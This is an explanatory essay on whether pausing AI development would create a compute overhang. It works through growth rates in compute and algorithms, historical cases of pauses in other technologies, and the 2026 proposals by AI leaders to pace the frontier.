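In Burtsev's fastest example, software alone would take less than half a year to go from one level to the other. Available compute grows by only about 12% in that time, so hardware would slow the change unless the ratio started at about 90 or more. If the ratio started at 2, the change would take 16 years with the same software, unless better algorithms reduced the compute needed. At Burtsev's growth rate, the ratio would rise from 2 to 90 if the software came about 15 years later.

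## Whether pausing AI development creates an overhang

Hanson wanted to postpone AI research to save money. Since 2023, people worried about the dangers of AI have called for a pause to gain time for safety. Critics of a pause argue that if developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, AI will leap forward when the pause ends. This would be the result of a training-compute overhang, the gap between possible and actual training runs.

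### The objection in 2023

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the idea of an overhang to argue for developing AGI soon. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. He added, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that short timelines seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang." Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

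Some readers of the post found this confusing. One objected that if AGI came within a few years, developers would still have plenty of room to buy more compute, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, hardware would be so good that an AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this but distinguished two kinds of ten-year delay. Researchers might work throughout and need ten years to succeed, or they might stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately, which is the case critics of a pause have in mind.

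Altman's plans fitted the argument badly. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* points out that he was also trying to increase the supply of AI chips. In a later comment on the post's LessWrong copy, its author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. These efforts cast doubt on Altman's motives, though his argument could still be right.

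Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used the overhang argument against a pause. She noted that most proposals exempt chip research, because chips have many other uses and governments would find that research much harder to stop. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of graphics processors doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could use all of it for training as soon as the pause ended, and Belrose expected "a rapid and fairly discontinuous increase in AI capabilities."

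Elsewhere in the essay, she gives a reason to expect a smaller jump. She thinks AI normally advances gradually because each further improvement in a neural network takes a multiple of the compute. By the same reasoning, 16 times the compute would bring only a limited improvement. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, that increase would remove about 23% of the error that training can remove. Nobody can say exactly how that would change a model's skills, but the jump would come after ten years without larger models.

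### A two-year halt

A pause could stop the largest training runs, research on algorithms, or chip production. Suppose that governments forbid any run larger than today's largest for two years and allow everything else. If affordable compute grows by a factor of g a year, the gap after t years is

gap = g^t

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the global supply of AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. If the compute a leading developer can afford keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap after a two-year pause is 25-fold. If budgets stay flat, developers gain only from better price-performance, which improves about 1.3-fold a year by Belrose's figure and 1.49-fold by Epoch AI's newer one. At 1.4-fold a year, the gap after two years is about twofold.

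Algorithms also improve, by a factor of about 3 a year on a common estimate. If the rule limits compute, developers can immediately use better algorithms in runs below the limit, so their models keep improving during the pause and only the gap in compute remains when it ends. A rule that limits model capability also holds back the gains from algorithms, which multiplies the gap by about 9 after two years.

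| Growth in compute during the halt | Gap if the rule limits compute | Gap if the rule limits ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, spending keeps growing | 25 | 225 |
| 1.4-fold a year, spending stays flat | 2 | 18 |
| None, no new chips | 1 | 9 |

The right-hand column measures effective compute and probably overstates the gap, because researchers need large runs to find or test some improvements. If governments also stopped research on algorithms, the middle column would give the gaps under both kinds of rule.

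Each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Measured in doublings, a 25-fold gap is about 70% of a 100-fold step, and a twofold gap is about 15%. Cheaper chips alone would therefore cause only a small jump after two years. The critics' argument about a short pause depends on companies continuing to increase their spending while they are not allowed to train larger models.

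Even then, 25 is closer to an upper limit. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments. After a halt, developers would likewise have to take chips away from other work to train a much larger model immediately.

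Some of the extra hardware would also make AI more powerful during the pause. Belrose points out that existing models give better answers when they can produce many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper compute lets them do more of this. She considers these gains a weakness of a pause, but they would also give people some experience of stronger AI before larger training runs resumed.

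### Whether companies would keep buying chips

Supporters of a pause reply that AI companies would order fewer chips if they could not train larger models, and that chip makers plan for the demand they expect. The overhang would then grow more slowly than the trend before the pause suggests.

How much a pause would reduce demand for chips depends on how much customers keep using finished models. When the heads of AI companies began to talk about slowing down in September 2026, the investment firm Invesco considered the effect on chip demand. Its *Are we slowing down AI progress?* names two main sources of growth in AI computing, better models and wider use, and says a real slowdown would threaten the first. The firm expected use to keep spreading, since current models were already useful and would get cheaper. Invesco has an interest in reassuring investors, but the argument is plausible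 for a halt of a year or two.

Chips that companies buy to serve customers also add to the overhang, because their owners can switch many of them to training later. A pause therefore creates a larger overhang if the AI business stays healthy than if it collapses. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats money, hardware and software as separate overhangs. In this model, if powerful AI is close, either investing more or pausing improvements in software efficiency can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when takeoff begins.

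If companies stopped buying chips during a pause, they might start again quickly afterwards. Second Thoughts describes the whole AI boom as the release of an overhang that existed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips without starting from scratch. The same factories would exist after a pause. But companies would still have to build data centres, which would take years and be visible to others.

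### Pauses in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had caught up after a pause, and his short answer was that there were none.

Heninger looked for technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips and cars on engines. For a case to count as an overhang, the technology had to follow a clear trend until an outside event, such as a war or a law, interrupted it. The input had to keep improving during the interruption and then quickly bring the technology back to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from 135 entries in a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

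The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when industry turned to the Second World War, and made little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. An earlier pause in the same record had led to no catch-up. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on the record and that, if it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner.

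Progress in optical cables paused because the fourth generation needed three major changes at once, when a new generation usually needed only one. On a graph, this progress looks even more like an overhang, with steady growth, a pause, and a rapid return to the trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Heninger excluded both technologies because no outside event had caused the pauses.

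The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of drinks before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that drinks had suddenly become much cheaper. He also mentions nuclear power, whose costs fell in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters hope that looser rules would bring costs back to their 1960s level, but they do not expect the much lower costs that the old trend would have reached by now.

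He suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the strict guidelines that replaced the ban a year later left the field with more rules than it had before.
- A ban drives away investors and talented people, and the people in particular are slow to return.
- An industry that loses a major customer improves its products more slowly, which is a problem for AI because it buys so many chips.

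Heninger's search is good evidence that catch-up after a pause is unusual. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if governments paused AI and then lifted the rule completely, because very few of his cases meet those conditions. For the land speed record, the input kept improving, the outside obstacle disappeared, and rapid progress followed. Another reason for caution, from a reader's comment at AI Impacts, is that many technologies are held back mainly by research on the technology itself, so a pause in that research leaves nothing to catch up with. If AI is held back by compute, it could behave differently.

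The land speed record also shows why the first two reasons matter. Nobody had banned fast cars, and jet engines came from a much larger industry that did not depend on those cars. A pause in AI would involve laws that somebody has to repeal, and the makers of computing hardware now depend heavily on AI. Heninger concluded that an overhang was plausible but should not be the default expectation, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

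### A jump or a delay

A faster catch-up can still leave AI arriving later than it would have without a pause. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year both before and after the halt, and that developers use the whole gap as soon as the halt ends. Any model too large for them to have trained during those years anyway then arrives late by

delay = t − ln(gap)/ln 5 years

If spending keeps growing and the gap is 25-fold, a two-year halt causes no delay, since developers end up with the compute they would have had anyway. If spending stays flat and the gap is about twofold, the delay is about 19 months. A larger jump after the pause means a shorter delay, so a pause cannot both cause the full jump and gain the full two years.

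The critics' worst case is a large jump in compute when a halt ends, because people would lose experience with intermediate models and gain almost no time in return. But a halt does delay models that developers would otherwise have built during it. If a dangerous system needed ten times today's compute, developers would normally reach that level after 17 months. With a two-year halt, they would reach it after 24 months, even if compute then jumped 25-fold, so everyone would gain seven months.

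Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit in steps. Belrose accepts that this would help but expects governments to lift a pause hastily, especially if other countries were catching up. Even if the limit rose tenfold a year while affordable compute kept growing fivefold, a 25-fold gap would take more than four and a half years to close, and training runs would grow unusually fast throughout.

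### What the time is worth

Belrose thought the time gained by a pause would be worth little, because alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, needs powerful models to work on. Researchers would be limited to models no stronger than GPT-4. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories had helped very little. She feared that during a pause they would again accept plausible ideas that nobody could test.

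Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, Belrose's argument about wasted time has weakened since she made it, but her argument about hardware has not changed.

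An overhang could also let more people build dangerous systems, a concern that Stephen McAleese raised in 2022. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train when a pause begins. Two years later, cheaper chips and better algorithms would cut the cost to about $57 million. The cost would also fall without a pause, but the leading companies would have moved ahead by then and might have better AI to defend against similar models built by others. During a pause, the leaders stop advancing and smaller companies catch up. Belrose adds that governments would find the pause harder to enforce as hardware got cheaper and smaller.

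Smaller companies learn from the leaders, however, so a pause slows them down as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That estimate is for a slowdown, and in a complete halt lasting years, even a developer working without outside help would eventually catch up.

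### The proposals of 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Harsh Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began to improve itself too quickly, but did not ask for a pause or for slower work on today's models. Whether slowing AI development in this way would create an overhang depends on what governments chose to limit.

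In his September essay, Amodei writes that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He says this pacing does not mean halting training. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), although in 2023 he had cited the overhang as a reason to reach AGI soon.

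In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons, none of which was an overhang: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answers these reasons in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. So the argument has moved from hardware to China and whether companies can be trusted to build AI safely.

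Several of the proposals could still create an overhang. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the limits would last until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Because these limits would apply to a model's ability, gains from better algorithms and hardware would both build up until researchers reached the milestone.

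*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that companies move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading existing AI faster. Wider use would keep chip orders high. Chip orders would also stay high under *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios, calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years and predicts that existing AI will bring years of growth if companies build more data centres. Companies could use those data centres to train much larger models after the pause, so the two countries would need a plan for lifting the limits.

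So far, companies have paused training only for weeks. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test its model Astra. In four weeks, compute that grows fivefold a year increases by 13%, and cheaper chips alone add less than 3%. Nobody could detect a change that small among the other differences between successive models. Other companies kept training, so chip makers had no reason to expect lower demand.

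A longer interruption can have just as little effect if research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that in his group's model, a six-week delay to a run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research delays the full automation of that research by about two months. Lifland wants to pause AI research itself, because developers who lose only a training run can spend the time preparing a better one.
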